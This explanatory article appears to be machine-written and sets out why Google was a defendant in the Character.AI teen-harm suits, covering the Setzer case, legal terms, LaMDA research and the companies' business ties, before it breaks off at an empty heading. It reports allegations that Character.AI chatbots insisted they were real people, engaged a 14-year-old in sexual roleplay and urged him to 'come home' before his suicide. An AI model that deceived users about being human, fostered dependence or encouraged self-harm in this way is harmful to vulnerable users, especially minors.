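# Why Google was a defendant in the Character.AI teen harm lawsuits

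## The lawsuits, the parties and the legal terms

Character.AI is an app where people chat with AI characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Orlando, Florida, sued the startup behind the app, Character Technologies, Inc., over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (the Garcia case), was the first of several that families brought over the deaths and injuries of teenagers who had used the app. Garcia also sued the startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

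Google neither owned nor ran Character.AI. Google's lawyers argued that it could not be liable for harm from an app it had not made or distributed. They also argued that investing in the startup and selling it services did not amount to helping it do wrong. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out those arguments in her May 2025 *Order* but kept Google in the case. In January 2026, Google, Character.AI and its founders agreed to settle the case. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

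The case against Google rested on its ties to Character.AI. The startup's founders had worked on chatbots at Google, Google Cloud supplied the startup with computing power, and in August 2024 Google licensed the startup's technology and hired the founders back.

### Character.AI and its founders

Every character on the app runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to generate replies. Some characters are ready-made, and users create others. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) describes how users create a character. The user enters a name, a one-line tagline, a description up to 500 characters long and a greeting that opens each conversation. A longer field, the "definition", usually holds sample dialogue. The user then chooses whether the character is open to everyone,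 to people with a link, or to nobody else. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, which affects how characters respond to them.

Garcia's lawyers argued that very little of a character's conversation comes from the person who created it. The creator may write the greeting, but the model generates everything after it, and the creator cannot read other people's conversations with the character. The lawyers alleged that a character could turn sexual even after its creator had instructed it not to. These claims mattered because Section 230, a federal statute, largely shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. Garcia's lawyers framed the complaint to avoid that protection, arguing that the company was responsible for the words because its own model produced them.

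The app looks and feels like ordinary messaging. Three dots appear before a reply, as if someone were typing, and the replies contain hesitations such as "Uhm" and "Heh". Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Most of what follows about the app's behaviour is also her allegation, and Conway assumed these allegations to be true. The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month. By November 2024 people had downloaded it more than 10 million times from the Apple and Google app stores. Before August 2024 it was rated suitable for children of 12 and over.

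Shazeer and De Freitas were Google engineers before they founded Character.AI. Shazeer co-wrote the paper on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, as the venture capital firm a16z noted when explaining its investment in Character.AI. De Freitas led the team that developed LaMDA, Google's conversational language model. They left Google in November 2021 to form the company and opened its app to the public on the web in September 2022. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that by January 2026 Shazeer was co-leading work on Google's main AI model, Gemini, and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

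### Sewell Setzer III

Conway took the account of Setzer in her May 2025 order from his mother's amended complaint. She assumed it was true in order to rule on the defendants' requests, and no jury ever heard it.

Setzer began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly with characters based on figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, but also with characters that posed as a teacher and a licensed therapist. Some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. According to his mother, he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the junior varsity basketball team. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a single day without the Daenerys character and that he felt he had fallen in love with it.

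He later paid for the premium version with a cash card he normally kept for school snacks, according to Garcia's original complaint. His schoolwork and mental health kept getting worse. His parents took him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and suspected social media.

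Setzer's parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024, after more trouble at school. He died by suicide on 28 February, aged 14. Shortly before his death he exchanged messages with the Daenerys character, and the app generated replies urging him to "come home". The May 2025 order misprints the year of his death as 2025.

Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that the platform had no mechanism to protect her son or to notify an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She blamed his death on prolonged abuse by the app's chatbots. One of the main questions at a trial would have been whether the app caused his death in the legal sense.

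### What the legal terms mean

A civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) sets out what happened, which legal rules the defendants broke and what the court should do about it. Garcia's first complaint ran to 93 pages, and she amended it twice. The statements of fact in a complaint are allegations, which the plaintiff has yet to prove. Some carry the phrase "on information and belief", which lawyers use when a plaintiff has reason to think something is true but no direct knowledge of it. Several of the most important allegations against Google were made on that basis, including the allegation that it had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.

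Before a plaintiff has to prove any of this, a defendant can file a motion to dismiss, a request to end a claim at the start. The judge assumes that the factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim. The judge does not have to accept a legal conclusion presented as a fact. Getting past this stage does not mean that the plaintiff has proved the allegations. For example, Garcia alleged that Google had access to the app's user data, including her son's. In the May 2025 order, Conway let a claim that depended on this go forward, but noted that the evidence might later show the allegation to be untrue.

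That evidence comes out in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The Garcia case got partway through discovery. By September 2025, Garcia's lawyers were citing sworn testimony from both founders and telling the court that discovery was still going on. Much of the testimony was blacked out in the public version of the lawyers' filing.

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. In Florida, a duty arises when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and that person can control the risk. A company that took every reasonable precaution was not negligent, even if somebody got hurt.

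Strict product liability lets a court hold a defendant liable "without proof of negligence or ill intent", as the legal news service JURIST put it in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The plaintiff must still prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Garcia alleged two defects, an unsafe design and a lack of adequate warnings. Software is harder to fit under these rules because the older legal authorities were written with physical goods in mind. The legal principles that Florida's courts follow list a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products, but give no definition that would settle whether a chatbot is one.

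John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability doesn't suit AI because it compensates for harms that are easy to see but discourages systems whose larger benefits are hard to see. He says courts cannot know enough to weigh the two. Supporters of strict liability usually reply that someone has to bear the loss, and that a company, unlike a family, can spread it across its business.

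Most lawsuits that survive a motion to dismiss never reach a jury, often because the parties reach a settlement, a contract that ends the dispute. Typically the defendant pays and the plaintiff gives up the claims, and no court decides who was right. A settlement in principle is an agreement to settle whose final terms the parties have not yet written and signed. The Florida filing of January 2026 announced a settlement in principle "to resolve all claims between them", as quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, so the agreement does not establish that Google did what the families alleged.

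### Why a plaintiff names a second, richer company

American law lets an injured person sue everyone who may share responsibility for the same harm. Besides the company that sold the finished product, a supplier can be liable for a defective part, and someone who knowingly gives a wrongdoer substantial help can be liable for the wrong. Garcia used both theories against Google. Leaving out a possible culprit is also risky because the remaining defendants can tell the jury that the absent company was the one at fault.

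A second defendant may also hold evidence. Courts can order outsiders to produce documents, but a plaintiff can generally demand more from a party to the case. If the dispute is about what engineers knew of a chatbot's dangers in 2020 or 2021, when Shazeer and De Freitas still worked at Google, many of the relevant records would be in Google's files. Garcia's lawyers wrote in the original complaint that they expected to find more claims through discovery. Even when discovery produces evidence, the plaintiff may not be allowed to see it. Garcia told the senators that her lawyers had reviewed statements her son made in the minutes before he died, but that she could not see them because Character Technologies had claimed them as trade secrets.

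Google's ability to pay also matters, because a verdict against a company with no money is worth little to the person who wins it. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, while AI startups can spend money quickly. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Character.AI cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 paying subscribers, who at $9.99 each would bring in roughly $1.4 million. The startup had raised large sums from investors, but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that it had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

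Any plaintiff's lawyer would recognise these reasons, but there is no proof that they motivated the families. Garcia's lawyers wrote that the losses should fall on the startup, its founders and Google because only they could spread the cost among the advertisers who benefited from the app. That is a conventional argument for strict product liability and is weak evidence of why she sued. Wealth is also not a ground for liability. A plaintiff still needs a legal theory that connects the second company to the injury, and Google fought the case by disputing those theories.

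### Timeline

- November 2021: Shazeer and De Freitas leave Google and form Character.AI.
- September 2022: Character.AI opens to the public on the web.
- 14 April 2023: Sewell Setzer III begins using the app.
- May 2023: Character.AI enters a partnership with Google Cloud.
- 28 February 2024: Setzer dies.
- 2 August 2024: Character.AI announces a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licenses its technology and rehires the founders.
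- 22 October 2024: Garcia files her complaint in federal court in Florida.
- 9 December 2024: Two families file a *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) in federal court in Texas, also naming Google.
- 24 January 2025: Character Technologies files its motion to dismiss the Garcia case.
- 20 May 2025: Conway signs the May 2025 order.
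- 1 July 2025: Garcia files her second amended complaint.
- 15 September 2025: Another suit begins, which appears in Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025).
- 16 September 2025: Garcia testifies before the Senate subcommittee.
- October 2025: Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18.
- 7 January 2026: A court filing discloses the settlement in principle in the Garcia case.
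- 12 October 2026: Character Technologies files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised process, and announces it in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).
- 4 November 2026: The bankruptcy court in Delaware approves the bidding rules for a sale, which the company publishes in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).
- November 2026: The attorneys general of 42 states move to block the sale over children's privacy, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.
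- 2 December 2026: The company names the winning bidders, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for the app and Disney for a licence and certain other assets, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).
- 7 and 8 December 2026: Scheduled court hearing on the sales.

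## How Google and Character.AI were connected before August 2024

Google's ties to Character.AI began with the chatbots that De Freitas and Shazeer developed as Google engineers. In the three years after they left, Google supplied their startup with computing power, acquired a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) from it and distributed its app through the Google Play store.

### Meena

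De Freitas worked on language software for Microsoft's Bing search engine until 2016, then moved to Google, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. Two Texas families alleged in their December 2024 complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, that he began building a chatbot at Google on his own as early as 2017. The chatbot became Meena, which Google researchers presented in January 2020. De Freitas was the first author of their paper, under the name Daniel Adiwardana.

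Many earlier chatbots relied on hand-written rules or stock replies. Meena was a single neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) describe training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

To find out how well Meena talked, the researchers asked human raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost any remark. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. Asking about both stopped a chatbot from scoring well with generic replies. The team wrote a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies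 sensible but none specific, which gave it an average of 35%. Meena averaged 79% and people averaged 86%. The other chatbots scored at least 23 points lower than Meena.

The versions of Meena that predicted text more accurately also held better conversations. This suggested that a larger model trained on more text might come close to talking like a person.

### How Google trained and tested LaMDA

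Google built that larger model and called it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. It announced LaMDA in May 2021 and published the full research paper in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a model with up to 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. Shazeer was also an author. He and De Freitas had left Google by the time the paper appeared, so a footnote recorded that they had done the work while there.

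In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. This took 1,024 of Google's specialised chips nearly 58 days. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on conversations that people had rated or corrected. This data amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data.

The ratings covered quality, safety and groundedness. For quality, five paid raters judged whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting. The reply earned each label if at least three raters agreed that it applied. An interesting reply was, for example, witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity.

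The researchers wrote safety rules for LaMDA that prohibited promoting self-harm and producing sexually explicit content, among many other things. Volunteers and paid workers then talked to the model, sometimes about sensitive topics and sometimes to try to provoke it into breaking a rule. Three raters checked each reply, which passed only if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation.

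To measure groundedness, the researchers took the replies that made claims about the outside world and calculated the share that an authoritative source supported. To raise this share, they trained LaMDA to check its drafts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. If a draft gave the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, for instance, the model could look it up and change the answer to 35.

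LaMDA also learned to predict the ratings that people would give. Before answering a user, it generated several candidate replies, discarded those with a low predicted safety score and ranked the rest by this formula, in which P is the predicted probability of each label:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and a wittier but less coherent one has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The first scores 3.2 and the second 3.1, so the user sees the first.

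Raters judged 92.3% of the fine-tuned LaMDA's replies sensible. Sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims, and the model cited a source in 65% of the cases that called for one. LaMDA scored higher than the paid workers on interestingness, although Thoppilan and colleagues warned that the workers had little incentive to be interesting. It remained well below them on safety and groundedness.

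The paper's safety results are the most relevant to what happened later. Larger models conversed better but were little safer, because they learned to imitate both the safe and unsafe material in their pre-training text. Only fine-tuning on human ratings improved safety substantially. Readers of the paper could therefore expect a large conversational model to be fluent and engaging well before it was safe.

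The researchers also had LaMDA play characters. They made it speak as Mount Everest by opening the conversation with a single greeting in which it introduced itself as the mountain. Raters found 91% of its replies consistent with the role, compared with 85% for a version without fine-tuning, so the ability to stay in character came mostly from pre-training. Character.AI's users later set up their characters in much the same way.

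### Users who treat a chatbot as a person

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that people tend to apply social expectations to machines that behave like humans, even when they know the machines are not human. Earlier research had found that people may share personal information with a chatbot that appears to do the same. The paper also warned that some users might not realise they were talking to a machine and others might attribute a personality to it. In either case, someone could use the technology to deceive or manipulate them.

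LaMDA's safety score covered individual replies, and the researchers acknowledged that it would miss harm that built up over time, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. They left it to future research to determine whether LaMDA might exploit users' trust.

Garcia's account of her son includes both attachment to a character and growing dependence on the app. The overlap with the paper's warning helps her show that researchers had recognised this kind of risk before Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. De Freitas and Shazeer were both credited on the paper. But the warning was general and part of a long discussion of limitations. It did not mention teenagers or predict that dependence on a chatbot could end in suicide. The Texas families' lawyers dated the paper to January 2021, a year too early, which made it look as if Google had published it while the founders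 still worked there.

### Google refuses to release the chatbot

Google did not release Meena or LaMDA to the public while De Freitas and Shazeer worked there. According to *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, De Freitas and his team wanted to release Meena, but Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Shazeer then joined the project, and he and De Freitas asked Google to release LaMDA and to build it into Google Assistant. Google refused both requests for the same reasons. In her May 2025 order, Conway dated the refusal to release LaMDA to 2021, based on an allegation in Garcia's amended complaint that she assumed to be true.

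The lawyers relied mainly on a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article, not an internal Google document. The passage they quoted said that executives had rebuffed the two engineers several times and had cited safety and fairness standards "in at least one" instance. The article is evidence that the refusals happened, but it does not establish that safety was the reason for all of them. The Texas families alleged on information and belief that Google was also worried about public controversy and brand damage.

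A refusal on safety grounds helps a plaintiff because it suggests that Google knew this kind of technology was risky. It also helps Google, which can say that it was cautious with its own chatbot. The phrase "safety and fairness" is broad, and much of the LaMDA paper's discussion of those subjects is about bias, offensive language and false statements. The phrase alone therefore does not show that anyone at Google had foreseen what Garcia says happened to her son.

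Garcia's lawyers found a more specific warning in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. Its title refers to the idea that a language model strings words together according to probability, without understanding them. The paper warned that "humans are prepared to interpret strings belonging to languages they speak as meaningful". Someone who reads fluent text naturally assumes that a person meant something by it and will stand behind it, but there is no such person when the text comes from a chatbot.

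Conway described this in the May 2025 order as a concern that Google employees had raised. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, worked on AI ethics at Google, but their co-author Bender did not work there. The Texas families alleged that Google had forbidden Gebru and Mitchell to publish the paper and then fired them for co-writing it. Google said at the time that Gebru had resigned. The families also described the paper as identifying a major risk of LaMDA, but the paper covers large language models in general and came out before Google announced LaMDA.

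Google soon had an example of the problem on its own staff. In 2022 it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly suggested that LaMDA had become sentient. By then Shazeer and De Freitas had left, but Google had not yet announced its cloud contract with their company.

The warning closest to Garcia's allegations came only months before the August 2024 deal. In a paper published then, Google researchers cautioned that a user of an AI companion could be "persuaded to take their own life", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*. Because of its date, the paper is poor evidence of what Google knew in 2021, when the founders left, or in the spring of 2023, when Setzer began using the app.

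### What the founders took with them

CRN reported that Shazeer had joined Google in 2000 and that De Freitas had been there for about five years when they left. CRN says they founded Character.AI in 2022, but the May 2025 order and the company's 2023 description of itself both give 2021. Shazeer later said in an interview that he could not "do anything fun" with language models at Google and wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible.

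The families' lawyers traced Character.AI's technology back to Google. A lawyer for Garcia called the unreleased Google chatbot the "precursor for Character.ai" (Fortune, 2025). "Precursor" could mean that the founders reused what they had learned, used methods Google had published, or took a model with them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Character.AI's founders almost certainly reused their know-how. They had spent years learning how to build conversational models, and the startup's 2023 announcement with Google Cloud presented them as two of the world's leading experts in the field. But engineers are generally free to use their skills elsewhere. Both companies are based in California, where the law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining or starting a competitor.

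Character.AI's founders could also use Google's published research, like anyone else. The transformer paper had been public since 2017 and the Meena paper since 2020, and the LaMDA paper appeared eight months before Character.AI's launch. Publishing a method is not enough to make Google responsible for the products that use it, since that would make Google responsible for most of the chatbots on the market.

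The most serious claim was that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". That would make Google the source of part of the product, and Garcia's lawyers later used the claim to argue that Google was liable as a component part manufacturer. But they made the allegation only on information and belief, and Conway introduced it with the words "It is even suggested". To prove it, they would have needed evidence such as copied code or parameters, or an early version that the founders had made with Google's equipment.

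Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the Texas families wrote that unnamed Google insiders said Character.AI's two founders had begun working on the startup before they left Google, using technology similar to Meena and LaMDA. This does not establish that they used the same models, and they could have planned the company while at Google without building its product there.

It would also matter whether Google had agreed to let the founders take a model, since if they had taken one without permission, Google would look more like a victim than a supplier. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, the families alleged, again on information and belief, that the departure was a shared plan in which Shazeer and De Freitas would leave for a time, develop the technology outside Google's safety policies and then hand it back. They also alleged that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had personally encouraged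 the two to stay and continue developing the technology behind LaMDA.

The founders' eventual return fits this story, but it fits equally well with Google wanting two valuable researchers back. Pichai's alleged attempt to keep them makes a planned departure less likely. So does a May 2024 *Financial Times* headline, cited elsewhere in the complaint, about Meta and Elon Musk's xAI competing to partner with Character.AI. A startup that had already promised its technology to Google would have had little to offer Meta or xAI.

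Google spokesperson José Castañeda told Bloomberg, in a 2025 report carried by Insurance Journal, that the two companies were "completely separate, unrelated" and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. The claim about the model is consistent with all of the two companies' public announcements, but "unrelated" is harder to accept because Google had signed contracts with the startup.

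### The cloud contract of May 2023

On 10 May 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced that Character.AI had chosen it as its "preferred cloud infrastructure". Cloud companies rent out computers in their data centres, so customers can run large services without buying the machines. Chatbots need a great deal of this computing.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in the model. For a model of LaMDA's size, that is about 274 billion operations per token, or nearly 14 trillion for a 50-token reply. An ordinary processor does relatively few calculations at once and would be far too slow to serve millions of users. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed to draw images on screens, does thousands in parallel. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) also works this way and was built specifically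 for AI. Companies use these chips to train models and to run them each time a user sends a message.

Under the contract, Character.AI would use Google's TPUs and rented machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs for both jobs. It was already using Google's AlloyDB database and planned to add another, Spanner, to serve more regions. Shazeer said in the announcement that the startup had recognised the strength of Google Cloud's technology "from day one", which suggests that it was a customer before May 2023. Setzer had begun using the app about four weeks before the announcement, so the contract covered most of the ten months he used it.

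Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, promoted the arrangement on stage at a developer conference that month, calling Character.AI a "partner" and saying that users would benefit from the two companies' combined AI capabilities, Futurism reported. The families' lawyers took such remarks as a sign that Google had helped to develop the product. But the services that Google Cloud listed for Character.AI were chips, machines and databases, not a Google language model. Kurian mentioned Google's own AI models in the announcement only as something the company offered to businesses in general. The simplest reading is that Google provided the computers and Character.AI provided the model, although a press release may leave out parts of a contract.

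Character.AI needed chips of this kind on a large scale. Myle Ott, one of its founding engineers, said in a Google Cloud video that without the chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product", and the Texas families quoted him. They also alleged, on information and belief, that the computing services were worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Ott's remark does not show that only Google could have supplied the chips, since other cloud companies also rented out Nvidia's GPUs.

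Google also sold computing power to other AI startups. In February 2023, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Google Cloud to train and run its models on GPUs and TPUs. The announcement also went further, with plans for the two companies to develop computing systems together. Such deals were ordinary business for Google, so the Character.AI contract alone gives little reason to single out the relationship between the two companies.

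The Texas families alleged, on information and belief, that by the spring of 2023 Google had put significant resources into studying the experience of using Character.AI and knew of the foreseeable harms. They gave no details of any such study. They cited an article about people getting the app to "talk dirty", published a month before the cloud announcement, so at least one of the risks was public by then.

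### The convertible note and the startup's other funding

A convertible note is a loan to a startup that usually turns into shares when the startup next raises money from other investors. It lets the investor and the startup postpone agreeing on what the startup is worth, which they would have to do if the investor bought shares immediately. The lender often pays less per share than the new investors because it took the risk earlier.

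Suppose a large company lends a startup $10 million at 5% annual interest, with the right to convert the debt into shares at a 20% discount. A year later the startup owes $10.5 million, and new investors agree to pay $10 a share. The lender converts at $8 and receives 1,312,500 shares, worth about $13.1 million at the $10 price. If the startup never raises more money, the lender keeps a claim for repayment, which ranks ahead of the shareholders if the business fails. Until the loan converts, the lender holds no shares and normally can't vote as a shareholder.

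Google could therefore have a large financial interest in Character.AI without owning any of it. The note's existence is well supported, because Conway cited both Google's own motion to dismiss and Garcia's complaint when she described it. Its size, its date and what Google gave for it are less clear.

Conway wrote in the May 2025 order that Google received the note "in exchange" for the cloud services, which she dated to May 2023. Bloomberg's account in Insurance Journal instead describes an investment that Google made in return for the note and a separate contract for cloud services. The timing also raises doubts about Conway's version. In November 2023, six months after the cloud announcement, Reuters' *Google in talks to invest in AI startup Character.AI* (2023) reported that Google was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly through convertible notes. Reuters'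 sources said this would add to the existing cloud partnership. If these talks produced the note that Google later held, Google acquired it in late 2023 at the earliest.

The difference affects how close the two companies were during the months at issue in the Garcia case. If Google accepted the note as payment for computing power, it had a stake in the startup's success almost from when Setzer began using the app. If the investment came out of the November talks, Google was mainly a supplier for most of the time he used the app and became an investor only in the last few months of his life, or possibly after his death.

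Accounts also differ on how much money Character.AI raised from others. According to the May 2025 order, the startup raised $193 million in "seed A funding" at about the time of the cloud contract. CRN reported a $150 million round in March 2023, led by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), that valued the startup at $1 billion. The Texas families' lawyers also gave the figure as $193 million, but the figure in the Reuters headline they cited in a footnote was $150 million.

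The lower figure is the better one for the March round. The extra $43 million may be from an earlier round. Startups usually call their first funding "seed" and the next "Series A", so "seed A" could be a garbled reference to both. Either way, a venture capital firm led the round about two months before Google Cloud announced its partnership.

By November 2023 the startup was also negotiating with venture capital investors over a share sale that might value it at more than $5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Google considers pouring hundreds of millions into AI chatbot startup Character.AI*. Calcalist's *Google in talks to invest ‘hundreds of millions’ into AI startup Character.AI* reported that month that people aged 18 to 24 accounted for about 60% of traffic to the startup's website. A prospective investor could see from this that the service appealed to young people, although the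 figure doesn't cover the mobile app or show how many users were under 18.

### Google Play and the age rating

Google also ran one of the two main stores that carried the app. In late November 2023, Google Play named it the first winner of its "Best with AI" award, with ChatGPT as the runner-up, Futurism reported. The Texas families alleged that the app also had an "Editor's Choice" badge in the store. Google's staff had evidently looked at the app and recommended it to users, beyond letting it through a routine check. Setzer had been using it for seven months when it won the award.

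In the May 2025 order, Conway did not specify which store had given the app its earlier rating of 12 and over. Garcia alleged in her original complaint that both stores had rated the app as safe for children under 13 until a few months before she sued. Developers generally obtain an age rating by answering a questionnaire about their app's content, so a low rating may result from the developer's answers. A store can still correct a rating or remove the app.

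The rating supports the families' argument that the startup offered its app to children. The rating's role in Setzer's case is less certain. He was 14 when he began using Character.AI, so a minimum age of 13 would not have excluded him either. A rating for older teenagers or adults might have alerted his parents, or prevented the download if they had set age limits on his phone.

Google Play's rules gave Google power over the Character.AI app. The store's current *AI-Generated Content* policy covers apps in which chatting with a bot is a central feature. Google may have used this power in early 2024. The news site The Information later reported that Google had warned the startup that it might remove the app over concerns about teenagers' safety, and that the startup responded by strengthening its filters against sexual, violent and other unsafe content. The report relied on one unnamed former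 Character.AI employee, according to a Bloomberg summary carried by Insurance Journal. Google declined to comment.

If the account is accurate, Google knew by then that the app might be unsafe for teenagers and was able to get it changed. It would also mean Google pressed for better protection, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it wanted the app to operate without safeguards. The summary dates the warning only to "early" 2024, so it could have come before or after Setzer's death on 28 February.

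## August 2024: Google licenses the technology and rehires the founders

On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced that Shazeer and De Freitas were returning to Google and that Google would license the startup's language models. The deal strengthened the ties between the two companies less than three months before Garcia sued them both.

### The official terms

Under the terms Character.AI set out in a blog post, Google would get a non-exclusive licence to the startup's existing language model technology, which Character.AI would still own and could license to others. The founders and some of the research team would join Google, and most of the staff would stay to run the app. Dominic Perella, the startup's general counsel and a former Snap executive, immediately became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. The startup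 also said it would receive more funding but did not disclose the amount, according to Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024).

Google confirmed that Shazeer would join its research division, Google DeepMind, with "a small number of his colleagues". The law firm Potter Anderson, which advised Google on the deal, also described it as a non-exclusive licence plus the return of the founders and some researchers.

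The defendants told Conway at a hearing in April 2025 that Google was the only licensee, according to a footnote in the May 2025 order. The licence could still be non-exclusive, and the startup's later agreement to license technology to Disney suggests that it had kept the right to license to others.

The blog post also said that Character.AI, which had until then trained its own models from scratch, now saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The company's leaders went further in a meeting with staff, saying the app would switch from in-house models to open-source ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* reported that Perella later told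 the *Financial Times* the startup had largely abandoned the race to build large language models.

### The price and the buyout

The $2.7 billion price comes from a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report. According to Shibu's *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*, the *Journal* also reported that people inside Google generally saw rehiring Shazeer as the main purpose of the deal. Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Conway wrote in the May 2025 order that the startup had announced a $2.7 billion deal, but she was relying on Garcia's amended complaint. Garcia's lawyers had cited the *Journal* for the figure in the original complaint.

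The terms of the buyout also come from unofficial accounts. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024), an unnamed source said existing investors would sell their shares at a price that valued the startup at $2.5 billion. According to The Information, the startup's leaders told staff that the price was about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times what investors had paid in 2023. The two accounts are consistent, because the March 2023 price had valued the company at $1 billion. The buyout valuation was half the $5 billion that the startup had discussed with investors in autumn 2023.

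Reuters put the startup's total venture capital funding at $193 million. This supports the view that the $193 million Conway attributed to a single round in 2023 included money from an earlier round.

Character.AI used Google's money to buy out its investors and then distributed ownership among its employees, according to *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, CosmicTaco's short summary of a *Financial Times* interview with Perella. The summary also says Google hired 20% of the staff. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the number as 30 out of roughly 130, or 23%, which would have left about 100 people.

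Google's convertible note ended with the deal. Conway wrote, again on the basis of Garcia's complaint, that Google "withdrew" it. That could mean that the startup repaid the loan or that Google cancelled it. Google could also have converted the note into shares, but its spokesperson Peter Schottenfels later said that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI, according to a brief from The Verge that techyes reposted as *Google is reportedly facing an antitrust probe over its Character.AI deal*.

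Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years. In June 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). He was working there by the time Character.AI went bankrupt in October (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

### Why a firm might license and hire instead of buying

Microsoft and Amazon had made similar licence-and-hire deals with AI startups earlier in 2024. Such deals can avoid a merger review, which is part of their appeal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger or purchase must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. In 2024 the requirement generally applied to deals worth more than $119.5 million.

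The law covers purchases of shares and assets. Hiring people is neither, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't normally count as an asset purchase because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. If Google had bought Character.AI outright for $2.7 billion, it would almost certainly have had to notify the government. If companies structure a deal to avoid filing, however, the regulations let officials disregard the structure and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

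The Decoder argued that Google wanted the startup's capabilities without an acquisition that would raise antitrust concerns. Garcia's lawyers wrote in the original complaint that deals of this type were "likely" an effort to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They inferred this from the amount of money involved and cited no internal document from either company.

Google had other reasons to avoid a purchase. It mainly wanted Shazeer, if the *Journal* was right, and it could hire him without taking over a chatbot app popular with teenagers. Google had also refused to release its own chatbot when he worked there, and owning Character.AI would have publicly associated it with a less restrained one. A buyer may inherit lawsuits, although neither company is known to have given that as a reason.

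Character.AI needed money because training models was expensive and its competitors were much richer. Garcia's own lawyers cited an Axios article whose headline attributed the deal to "fundraising fatigue". The licence let investors get their money out, the founders return to Google, which had far more computing power, and the remaining staff keep the app running. Avoiding merger review may also have been a motive, and the public evidence does not show which motive mattered most.

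### The Justice Department's inquiry

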